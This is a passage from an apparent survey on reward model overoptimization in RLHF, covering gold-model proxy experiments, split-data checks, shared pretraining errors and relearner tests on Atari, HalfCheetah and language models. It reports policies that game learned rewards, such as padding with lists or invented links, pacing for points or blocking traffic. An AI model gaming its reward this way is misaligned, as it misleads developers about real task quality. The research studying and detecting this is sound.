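In the survey already mentioned, Wang and colleagues cite an anonymous 2025 manuscript to report that reward models that reason before judging lead on validation data but often lose that lead when used to train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) has the same title as the manuscript and reports the same finding, with more detail and many caveats.

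A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better, instead of producing a score. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of these judges on creative writing: "answer-only" judges, which write just the verdict, and "thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning first. As a stand-in for ground truth, they used a larger judge trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. They used its verdicts on pairs of human-written stories to train the smaller judges and test their accuracy.

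Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies on the judges' verdicts. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and an update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the larger judge. Policies trained with thinking judges also dropped further from their peak by the end of the run, losing 130 rating points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

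The most accurate version of a single judge also did not always train the best policy. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%. Training had raised this kind of judge's accuracy from 60% to about 83%. Yet in a separate comparison, the policy trained with an untrained thinking judge finished at 542 points, while the one trained with a trained judge peaked at 803 and finished at 501.

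These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and either the reasoning or the method could be responsible. The larger judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge model to compare the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to a coin flip. No human rated the stories. The measured accuracy covers only human-written stories, and the stored data did not allow a reliable check of the judges on the policies' own stories. Still, the accuracy test and the ratings ranked the two kinds of judge in opposite orders, even though both used the same larger judge as their standard.

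### Using accuracy as a filter

Accuracy is most useful for rejecting reward models. A reward model that can't rank the policy's own responses better than chance gives training little signal for improving them, and the poor policies at the low end of the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues are consistent with this. They call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. The InternLM2 1.8B result is a reason not to apply this filter too mechanically, since a reward model with low accuracy on another model's polished responses may still rank a weak policy's responses accurately.

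The case for choosing a reward model by accuracy is stronger for best-of-n with a modest n. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, and the correlation of 0.87 suggests that imperfect accuracy is still informative. With a larger n, rare errors like those in Gans's example matter more, and an ordinary test set will probably miss them. Some benchmarks test for distribution shift by changing the wording, length or language of the responses, but they still involve no optimization.

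A high score on held-out comparisons doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning with the reward model will improve the policy, how long any improvement will last, or whether it will carry over to a different policy. A developer could use accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses to narrow a list of reward models to a few, then run a short training trial with each and compare the resulting policies on an external measure.

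## Using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the truth

To find where quality peaks, researchers have to measure it at many levels of optimization, and neighbouring levels differ so little that each measurement takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human judges with a large, fixed reward model. Their experiment treats this model's score, the gold reward, as the truth, and they can compute it for any response.

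### The design step by step

1. **Choose a gold reward model.** Gao and colleagues used the reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model.
2. **Collect responses.** The starting policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned from human-written example answers, writes two responses to each prompt.
3. **Label them.** The gold model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score always counts as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept back 10% for testing.
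4. **Train the proxies.** Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from the other 90,000 comparisons. They learn only which response won, not the gold scores.
5. **Optimize against each proxy.** The researchers either raise n in best-of-n or run PPO for longer. They turned the KL penalty off in most PPO runs.
6. **Score the results twice,** once with the proxy and once with the gold model.

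Because the labels contain no noise, a proxy's errors come from its small size, its limited data or the shift toward responses unlike those it learned from, rather than from inconsistent judges. The gold model is always larger than the proxy, just as human judgement is presumably more complicated than the reward model that imitates it.

### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

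best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises early in optimization, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak fell at n = 1,000, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion draws per prompt, so in practice best-of-n would lose only part of it. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can reach that point by training for longer, since KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty.

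Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, only afterward, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Neither formula fit the proxy's own scores satisfactorily, so the proxy-gold gap is harder to forecast than the gold reward.

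The reinforcement learning formula also works for policies trained directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits it to their win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stopped helping. Under the simple noise model described earlier, independent noise in the proxy could not produce the decline on its own.

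### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimized further before the stronger model's score peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Researchers can therefore predict the peak for a larger proxy from a few runs with small proxies, if the trend continues.

More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training it on four times as many different comparisons improved the score substantially.

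Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this pattern might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

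The researchers also tried a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, it let the policy reach a higher proxy reward but did not raise the gold reward. Its effect was like stopping training early. They suspect this result is sensitive to their training settings.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues tried to find one. They ask how far a policy should move from its starting point when the reward model was trained on M comparisons.

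Their theory treats the problem as a choice among many possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of these responses relevant. For any policy with a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

average gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms in the minimum reflect two separate limits:

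- **Distance.** Moving the average of a normal distribution up by δ standard deviations costs a KL divergence of δ²/2. A budget of K therefore buys at most √(2K) standard deviations, and doubling the gain takes four times the budget.
- **Information.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect ranking of those only allows the policy to pick the best, and the best of N normal draws lies at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

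If p is 0.01, the information limit is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain.

The theory implies that K should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one allows more distance than the information supports. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons under this rule.

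The rule is loose as practical advice. It gives a rate of growth but no starting value, because nobody can measure p for a real language model. There is also a gap between the bounds in the proofs. Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that keeps gaining until K reaches ln(p√(2M)), and show that no policy can gain beyond ln(1 + 2pM). For large M, the two limits on the reward differ by a factor of at most about √2, but the corresponding values of n differ much more. When the dataset doubles, the proofs allow the number of draws to grow by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 2.

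The theory doesn't explain overoptimization either. In the proofs, the proxy is the best estimate of each response's gold reward that the comparisons allow. Average proxy reward then equals average gold reward, so more optimization may stop raising gold reward but can't lower it. The decline in the experiments must come from something the theory omits, such as a neural network extrapolating badly to unfamiliar responses.

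### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. The starting policy, another Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts. Pairing these gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all.

They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, more than a million responses in total. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. They then fitted the height of that peak with a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), and compared this with other formulas. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak height that each formula accounts for, in four of the ten settings:

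| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

To create the noisy labels, the researchers drew each preference at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The pattern still held, but the fits were somewhat weaker. Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more data to see the predicted law clearly when labels are noisy.

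These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. With the smallest proxy, the two formulas fit about equally well, and ln M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. This is expected because the two quantities have a correlation of about 0.999 over the range tested and each fit uses only ten proxies. With exact labels, √(ln M) fit the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

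Increasing M, the number of comparisons, also increased the number of prompts, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Adding prompts probably helps more than adding comparisons on the same prompts, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The reweighting rows are the closest the experiment comes to reinforcement learning. The researchers multiplied the proxy reward of each of the 8,192 sampled responses by a constant that sets the optimization pressure, then weighted the response in proportion to the exponential of the result. This approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty without training one. But it can only redistribute probability among responses the starting policy has already written, whereas a policy in training can learn to write responses that would almost never appear in such a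 sample.

The fits describe the height of the peak, not its position. The researchers found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. A direct test of their rule would set K in advance from the dataset size and measure how much gold reward the policy loses compared with the true peak. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Errors among the best responses

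Gold rewards also let researchers choose which responses a proxy scores wrongly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares proxies that are wrong about the best responses with proxies that are wrong about the worst, using an exact calculation with no training run.

They give each response a gold reward between 0 and 1, spread evenly, so that a response with a gold reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting policy writes. A proxy that errs at the top reverses the order of the best responses and scores the rest correctly. A proxy that errs at the bottom reverses the order of the worst. The policy is the ideal one under a KL penalty with strength λ. Their formula gives these average gold rewards, from a starting value of 0.5:

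| λ | KL divergence | No errors | Worst half reversed | Best fifth reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.632 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.595 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.845 | 0.550 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.810 | 0.510 |

Reversing the worst half does almost no harm, and the harm shrinks as optimization continues because the policy soon stops producing those responses. Reversing the best half produces an early peak, then a fall nearly back to the starting level.

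Accuracy on held-out comparisons would be misleading here. A proxy that reverses the order of the worst half of responses and one that reverses the order of the best half both order 75% of random pairs correctly. A proxy that reverses only the best fifth orders 96% correctly, yet under heavy optimization it produces a much worse policy than the proxy that reverses the worst half. Zhang and colleagues also found that ranking the top 10% correctly is enough to approach the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even if the proxy ranks everything else incorrectly.

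That last finding assumes that a proxy can confuse bad responses with one another but never rates a bad response above a good one. The third response in Gans's example breaks this assumption because it has the lowest true value and the highest proxy reward. "Errors at the top" should therefore mean errors about the responses the proxy rates highest, which may include very bad ones.

Errors at the top are also not always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a reward error can slow training, make almost no difference or even speed up the rise in true reward, depending on the combination of proxy, starting policy and learning algorithm. The uneven reward model in the earlier example is one such case. It put two responses in the wrong order but still trained a better policy than an accurate but flat one.

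Some evidence suggests that real proxies are weakest where Zhang and colleagues calculated that weakness matters most. They built rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, and compared them with the verdicts of a stronger judge, GPT-4.1. The rubrics agreed with the judge on 40% to 49% of pairs of responses from a strong model and 66% to 70% of pairs from a weak model. The researchers counted ties as errors, and good responses may often tie, so the lower figures don't mean that the rubrics did worse than chance. But a tie gives the policy no reason to prefer the better response, and policies trained on the less refined rubrics peaked early and then declined.

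### Splitting the human comparisons in two

A gold model supplies its own labels. Developers who already have human comparisons can run a related check without a gold model. They split the comparisons in half and train a separate reward model on each half. One (the training model) scores the policy during training, and the other (the checking model) only measures the result.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this design at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their data came from crowdworkers who chatted with a language model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each one throughout training with checking models of all seven sizes. In one set of runs, every policy trained on a 52-billion-parameter reward model, while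 in another, each trained on a reward model of its own size.

In all cases, the training reward model and the checking model gave very similar scores early in training, but the checking model's scores were lower later on. The gap opened at higher rewards, and larger reward models were more robust than small ones. Policies trained on small reward models eventually scored poorly with the largest checking model.

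The checking model works like a test set. Some of a reward model's errors come from chance features of its training comparisons, such as a few judges who happened to like a certain phrase. The checking model is trained on the other half of the data, which has different chance features, so it doesn't reward the policy for exploiting those errors. A gap between the two models' scores is a sign that the policy is exploiting them.

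The same check works for best-of-n. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) trained two reward models on separate parts of each dataset, used one to pick the best response and scored that response with both. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, the two scores diverged only at large n. On SHP, a set of Reddit preferences, they diverged from about n = 4. Datasets therefore vary a lot in how far a reward model can be optimized against before its scores become unreliable.

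A drawback of this check is that each model trains on only half of the comparisons. If a developer then trains a final reward model on all the data, that model will probably be better, but the check never tested it.

### Errors that both models share

Neither design detects an error that both reward models make. Suppose a policy's score on its training model rises by three points, one from real improvement, one from a quirk in that model's data and one from a mistake both models share. The checking model's score rises by two points, so the gap between the two models is one point, even though the training model overstates the improvement by two.

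Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make their check inconclusive, and their data contain a likely example. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, because they weren't expected to check facts. A reward model trained on either half of the data would learn to favor invented links, so both scores could rise as the policy produced more of them.

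Shared pretraining is another source. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured its effect by pretraining the same language model five times at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text each version learned from. The team then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries at the largest size, the average was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

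Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on each half of their data, and the two models' scores diverged under optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of n responses and scored the pick with others. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored it much higher than those from different runs, and the gap persisted in larger models. When two reward models from different runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Bai and colleagues' two models had the same pretraining, so the gap between their scores probably understates the amount of reward hacking.

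Separate pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one test, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons contained lists, but by the end of training roughly half of the policy's responses did. All five reward models had come to overrate lists, even though the data gave them no obvious reason to. In the summarization task, the policy's summaries doubled in length.

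The choice of judge also changed the results. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, used as a gold model, and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. A larger judge can therefore miss reward hacking if it was trained on the same data.

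### A gold model is not a person

In a gold-reward experiment, mistakes that the proxy shares with the gold model can't show up as errors, since the gold score is correct by definition. But a proxy built from a model similar to the gold one may imitate it more easily than it would imitate a person, in which case the experiment will make learned rewards look safer than they are. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model from a different family than their proxies, which should weaken this objection, though different families still learn from much of the same text.

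One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows a gold model scoring a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, best-of-n returned the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it returned a pothole, with a muddled explanation about damage to passing vehicles, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are much noisier than averages over many, but the average still depends on how accurate the gold scores are.

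They also say their experiments leave out the mismatch between the judges' labels and what people really want. A person may choose an answer that only looks right, and a gold model trained on such choices learns the same mistake. Anything the gold model overrates then counts as a gain in the experiment.

Human judgements also vary in ways that a single model's don't. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used language models as simulated judges and found no overoptimization with plain GPT-4 labels. Anyone relying on those labels would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it can with human data. Overoptimization appeared when they added random errors to the labels, and was strongest when they also drew the labels from 13 different simulated judges. Gao and colleagues saw a decline even with exact labels, so noise isn't always necessary. But the simulation's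 settings can decide whether overoptimization appears, so a curve that never turns down may reflect the simulated judges and not the reward model.

The two designs are thus better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a policy's gold reward falls, or the scores from the two halves of the data diverge, the developer has good reason to stop or improve the reward model, because the problem showed up despite the errors the models share. If neither happens, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting a weakness that every model in the experiment shares. Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which people compare saved versions of the policy from different points in training. They used the split mainly because those comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

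## Freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it

Human judges and gold reward models both make mistakes, but in games and simulated robot tasks a program can compute the true reward exactly. Researchers often train the reward model and the policy together on these tasks. They repeat a cycle in which the policy acts, an annotator compares short clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new scores. If the policy ends up performing well, the process worked in that run. This doesn't show that the final reward model describes the task, because the policy learned from a long series of earlier reward models and never had to learn from the last one alone.

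### How the test works

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the policy that grows up alongside the reward model the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips. Their test has four steps:

1. Train the reward model and the sampler together.
2. Freeze the reward model, so that its scores no longer change.
3. Train a new policy, the relearner, on the frozen scores, starting from random parameters.
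4. Measure the true reward of both policies.

The relearner starts with clumsy behaviour that the sampler stopped producing long ago, and it may later reach situations that the sampler never visited. The frozen reward model has to score both well enough to guide the relearner. The test requires a new policy as well as a frozen reward model. Opryshko and colleagues froze a reward model as a control for a new method, but they continued training the same policy.

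A relearner can earn little true reward for several reasons, and its proxy reward helps to tell them apart. In this table, high and low are relative to the sampler:

| Relearner's proxy reward | Relearner's true reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The frozen reward can train a new policy |
| High | Low | The relearner found behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Low | Low | The scores gave a beginner too little guidance, or the learning algorithm failed |

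An oracle run, which trains another new policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, helps interpret the last row. If the oracle run fails too, the algorithm is probably at fault.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their policies first imitated an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model without access to the game score. Each comparison was between two 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program with access to the score made the comparisons. A full run had 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons. The clips covered at most 340,000 steps, so the reward model had to extrapolate for more than 99% of the policy's steps.

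For each game, the researchers took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than joint training in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In the one run plotted for each of these three games, the proxy reward climbed while the game score collapsed, so the new agents were exploiting errors in the reward model rather than simply failing to learn.

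This problem did not show up in the scores from joint training. In Private Eye, a version of joint training that also used comparisons generated automatically from the expert's games averaged 52,000 points, while the same learning algorithm averaged 42,500 when trained on the game score itself.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to timing. The learned and true rewards generally agreed well when summed over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. Suppose a game awards 100 points for opening a door, and the reward model gives 4 points for each of the 25 steps leading up to it. A clip of the whole approach totals 100 points either way, so only comparisons involving clips that end before the door opens would expose the error. An agent that paces near the door for 1,000 steps would collect 4,000 points from the reward model and none from the game.

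The three games where performance collapsed are the ones Ibarz and colleagues added to the usual test set because they are hard to explore. Points are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain none, and the reward model learns little from those pairs.

They think continued feedback corrects errors in the reward model. When a policy begins to exploit an error, the behavior appears in the clips, the annotator prefers other clips, and the next update lowers the reward for that behavior. This would explain why the game score sometimes dropped only temporarily as the proxy reward rose during joint training, especially when the comparisons contained errors, while persistent reward hacking appeared only in the frozen runs.

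However, unlike joint training, the frozen runs use a new policy and receive no further feedback. A new policy might explore differently from the sampler and find a loophole that the sampler never reached. Running the sampler on the frozen reward, or giving the new policy fresh feedback, would help separate the effects of these two differences.

Repairing the learned reward also requires an annotator who recognizes the exploit. A program that reads the game score always recognizes it, but human annotators in the same study made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the resulting policy was passive.

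### A better sampler can leave a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearners fail. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. Over 50 rounds, a program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, picking the preferred clip at random with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula and the true reward. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds. It trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total was 1 million steps, and for 160,000 when the total was 8 million.

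Each budget had ten reward models, with five relearners trained on each. Samplers with larger budgets earned more true reward, but relearners earned less true reward the larger the sampler's budget had been. A researcher who picked the reward model with the best sampler would therefore have picked a poor one for training a new policy. The 50 relearners at each budget share ten reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent trials, but the trend holds across several budgets.

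McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the clips used to train the reward model. In one of the 8-million-step runs, nearly all the clips showed behaviour with high true reward, whereas the clips from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range. A reward model trained mostly on competent running learns to make fine distinctions between good runs. But a relearner starts with a robot that is still falling over, and the model's scores for that behaviour are largely guesswork.

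The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because a longer budget changes more than the mix of clips. A direct test would replace some clips in the 8-million-step dataset with early ones and check whether the relearners recover.

The effect was also absent from a simpler task, where the agent has to reach one corner of a 10 × 10 grid. Training the sampler for longer did not visibly harm the relearners, which did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues think such a small task leaves little room for a gradual decline, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards started to grow after 400,000 steps, but the relearners' performance did not drop, so a learned reward can move away from the true reward by this measure without producing a worse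 policy.

### Five reward models in a two-room task

In another task, the agent moves around a 20 × 20 grid divided in half by a wall with a gap two cells wide, and earns reward for staying in the inside half. McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training relearners, so the learning algorithm can't explain any failures.

In 20 runs with a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. When the reward was instead the average score of an ensemble of five models, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same with one model as with five, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

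The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside half. The reward models' scores there were close to arbitrary, and some outside cells scored higher than any inside cell. A policy that maximizes the score therefore goes to those cells.

A rough calculation shows how averaging helps. Suppose the scores for 200 unvisited cells are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, and the best cell inside the room scores 10. The highest of the 200 scores averages about 11, so the agent leaves the room. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8 and the average highest score to about 4.9, so the agent stays.

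Ensembles help with arbitrary errors in places that the data don't cover, and the learned rewards in the two-room task have few errors of other kinds. Ensembles can be less help with real reward models, because the models can share errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, all five models overrated lists.

McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training, which helped in their small tasks, may not help in large ones. The true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs, and it isn't clear that the Atari failures have the same cause as the failures there.

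### Resetting a language model in every round

Language model developers sometimes train in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and fitting a new reward model each time. They can start each round from the latest policy or reset to the original policy. A reset policy closely resembles a relearner, because it trains on a fixed reward model that learned partly from another policy's responses.

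Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these options over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the comparisons and measured the results.

Resetting the policy each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Reset policies improved with each round, although the gains shrank after the third and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

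This is the opposite of the HalfCheetah result, where the samplers did well and the new policies did badly. Here the continuing policy had lasting damage from training on its first, weakest reward model, including a loss of variety in its responses that left little variation for later training to use. The gap between sampler and relearner therefore depends on the sampler's training history as well as the quality of the reward.

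The same experiments bear on McKinney and colleagues' explanation about clips. Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of data and reset the policy each time:

- **Latest only.** The comparisons came from the most recent policy, as if only late clips had survived.
- **Mixed.** An equally large sample came from all rounds, including the first, when the policy had not yet trained on any reward model.
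- **Everything.** The reward model learned from all the comparisons so far.

In this setting, the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the mix. Using all the data gave a clear improvement, while the mixed data gave only slightly better results than the latest data. The mixed data should have done much better if coverage of early behaviour were the main problem.

That isn't strong evidence against the explanation for HalfCheetah. A reset language model already writes fluent answers, while a new robot policy moves at random, so the language model goes through much less unfamiliar behavior during training. The latest-only version also had four runs, while the others had eight.

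### Retraining on repaired rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the relearner test to a different kind of reward, a function written by a person plus a correction learned from comparisons. In a traffic simulator, for example, the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Self-driving cars trained on it block the on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast and leaves other vehicles stuck. The method compares the trained policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and adjusts the reward until the trained policy stops exploiting it.

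The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with three random seeds in the traffic task, a pandemic task in which the policy sets lockdown levels, and the glucose task described earlier. When trained for as long as during the repair, the new policies were close to optimal in all three tasks.

With longer training, performance held steady in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task. In the glucose task, the new policies deteriorated, but only after many more steps than the repair had used. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used.

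That advice is sensible but narrow, because how hard a policy optimizes depends on more than the number of steps. A larger network or a more efficient algorithm might reach the glucose problem within the old limit.

The repair procedure may also have made the first part of the test easier to pass. In these three tasks, every round of repair began by resetting the policy to the reference policy's weights. Each version of the reward therefore trained a policy from the same starting point, and the next comparisons came from that policy's behavior. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the sampler was not reset between rounds, so their reward models were not repeatedly used to train a policy from the start.

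Resets don't guarantee a good reward. The paper also tested a reward learned entirely from comparisons, in a grid where a robot should water every tomato plant. A new policy was trained on each version of the reward, and performance swung from round to round. After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward model gave the robot reward for every step onto a tomato cell, because trajectories that visited more tomatoes had always won. The new policy therefore stayed at one tomato and collected the proxy reward repeatedly, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. The learned rule fit the comparisons, and its error appeared only when a policy maximized the learned reward.

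### When one good policy is enough

McKinney and colleagues accept that a good sampler is enough, and that the reward model can be discarded, if the policy only has to work passably in the environment where it trained. They add that such a method has not really learned a reward. At most, it has used a reward model to learn a policy from preferences.

Some methods, such as adversarial imitation learning, can produce an excellent policy but a learned reward that can't train a new one. In adversarial imitation learning, a model called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when its behaviour passes for the expert's. If the imitation succeeds, the discriminator has no difference left to detect, so its scores carry little information. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that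 the final discriminator can't train a new policy from scratch.

The objection is right about that case. Someone who will release the sampler, and has measured its true reward or its quality by a good external measure, learns more about the product from that measurement than from any relearner. But the sampler's success doesn't justify a claim about the reward model. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared a method designed to recover a reusable reward with an ordinary adversarial one. The two methods imitated about equally well, but the first did far better when the researchers changed how the environment responds to actions and trained on the learned reward there.

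The relearner test is necessary when a reward has to train a policy other than its own sampler, even if the only change is a new random seed. One successful relearner is weak evidence. If 40% of new policies fail when trained on a frozen reward, one trial has a 60% chance of missing the problem, while five trials have about an 8% chance. A claim about a learning method, rather than one particular reward, also requires testing several reward models, because in the two-room task the failures varied from one reward model to the next.

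McKinney and colleagues mention wanting to train a later policy with a more powerful algorithm or a different architecture, but their HalfCheetah relearners used the same algorithm as the samplers. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about how a reward holds up under a stronger optimizer. The glucose result shows that longer training alone can turn a pass into a failure. The relearner should use the strongest algorithm and the longest training that anyone plans to use with the reward.

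Reusing a learned reward to train a new policy is the most demanding case, and it is common for language models. In the simplest form of RLHF, developers collect comparisons once, train a reward model and freeze it before the policy starts to learn. No sampler is trained alongside the reward model, so there is none to fall back on if the frozen reward fails. The same is true for anyone who downloads a published reward model, and they may use it on a policy its makers never saw. For example, the Llama-based reward models often failed to improve the Tulu policy despite their high benchmark scores.

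This method requires a full training run for each relearner and a way to measure the result. In a simulator, the true reward is already available for this. For a language model, a developer has to use an external measure, which may share some of the reward model's errors.

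## Comparing a frozen reward model with one that keeps learning

To measure how much freezing a reward model harms training, researchers start several policies from the same point and let the reward model keep learning for only some of them. They call each version of the run an arm. The relearner test can't isolate this effect because it also changes the policy, as in the Atari runs.

A gap between the arms could have several causes, because an updated reward model usually also receives new labels, newer examples and more computation.

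### What each arm isolates

Six arms recur in this research, though none of the studies described here uses all of them:

| Arm | What learns | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | The policy, on the observed reward | The damage that a flawed reward does without a safeguard |
| Frozen policy | Nothing | Whether further training helps at all |
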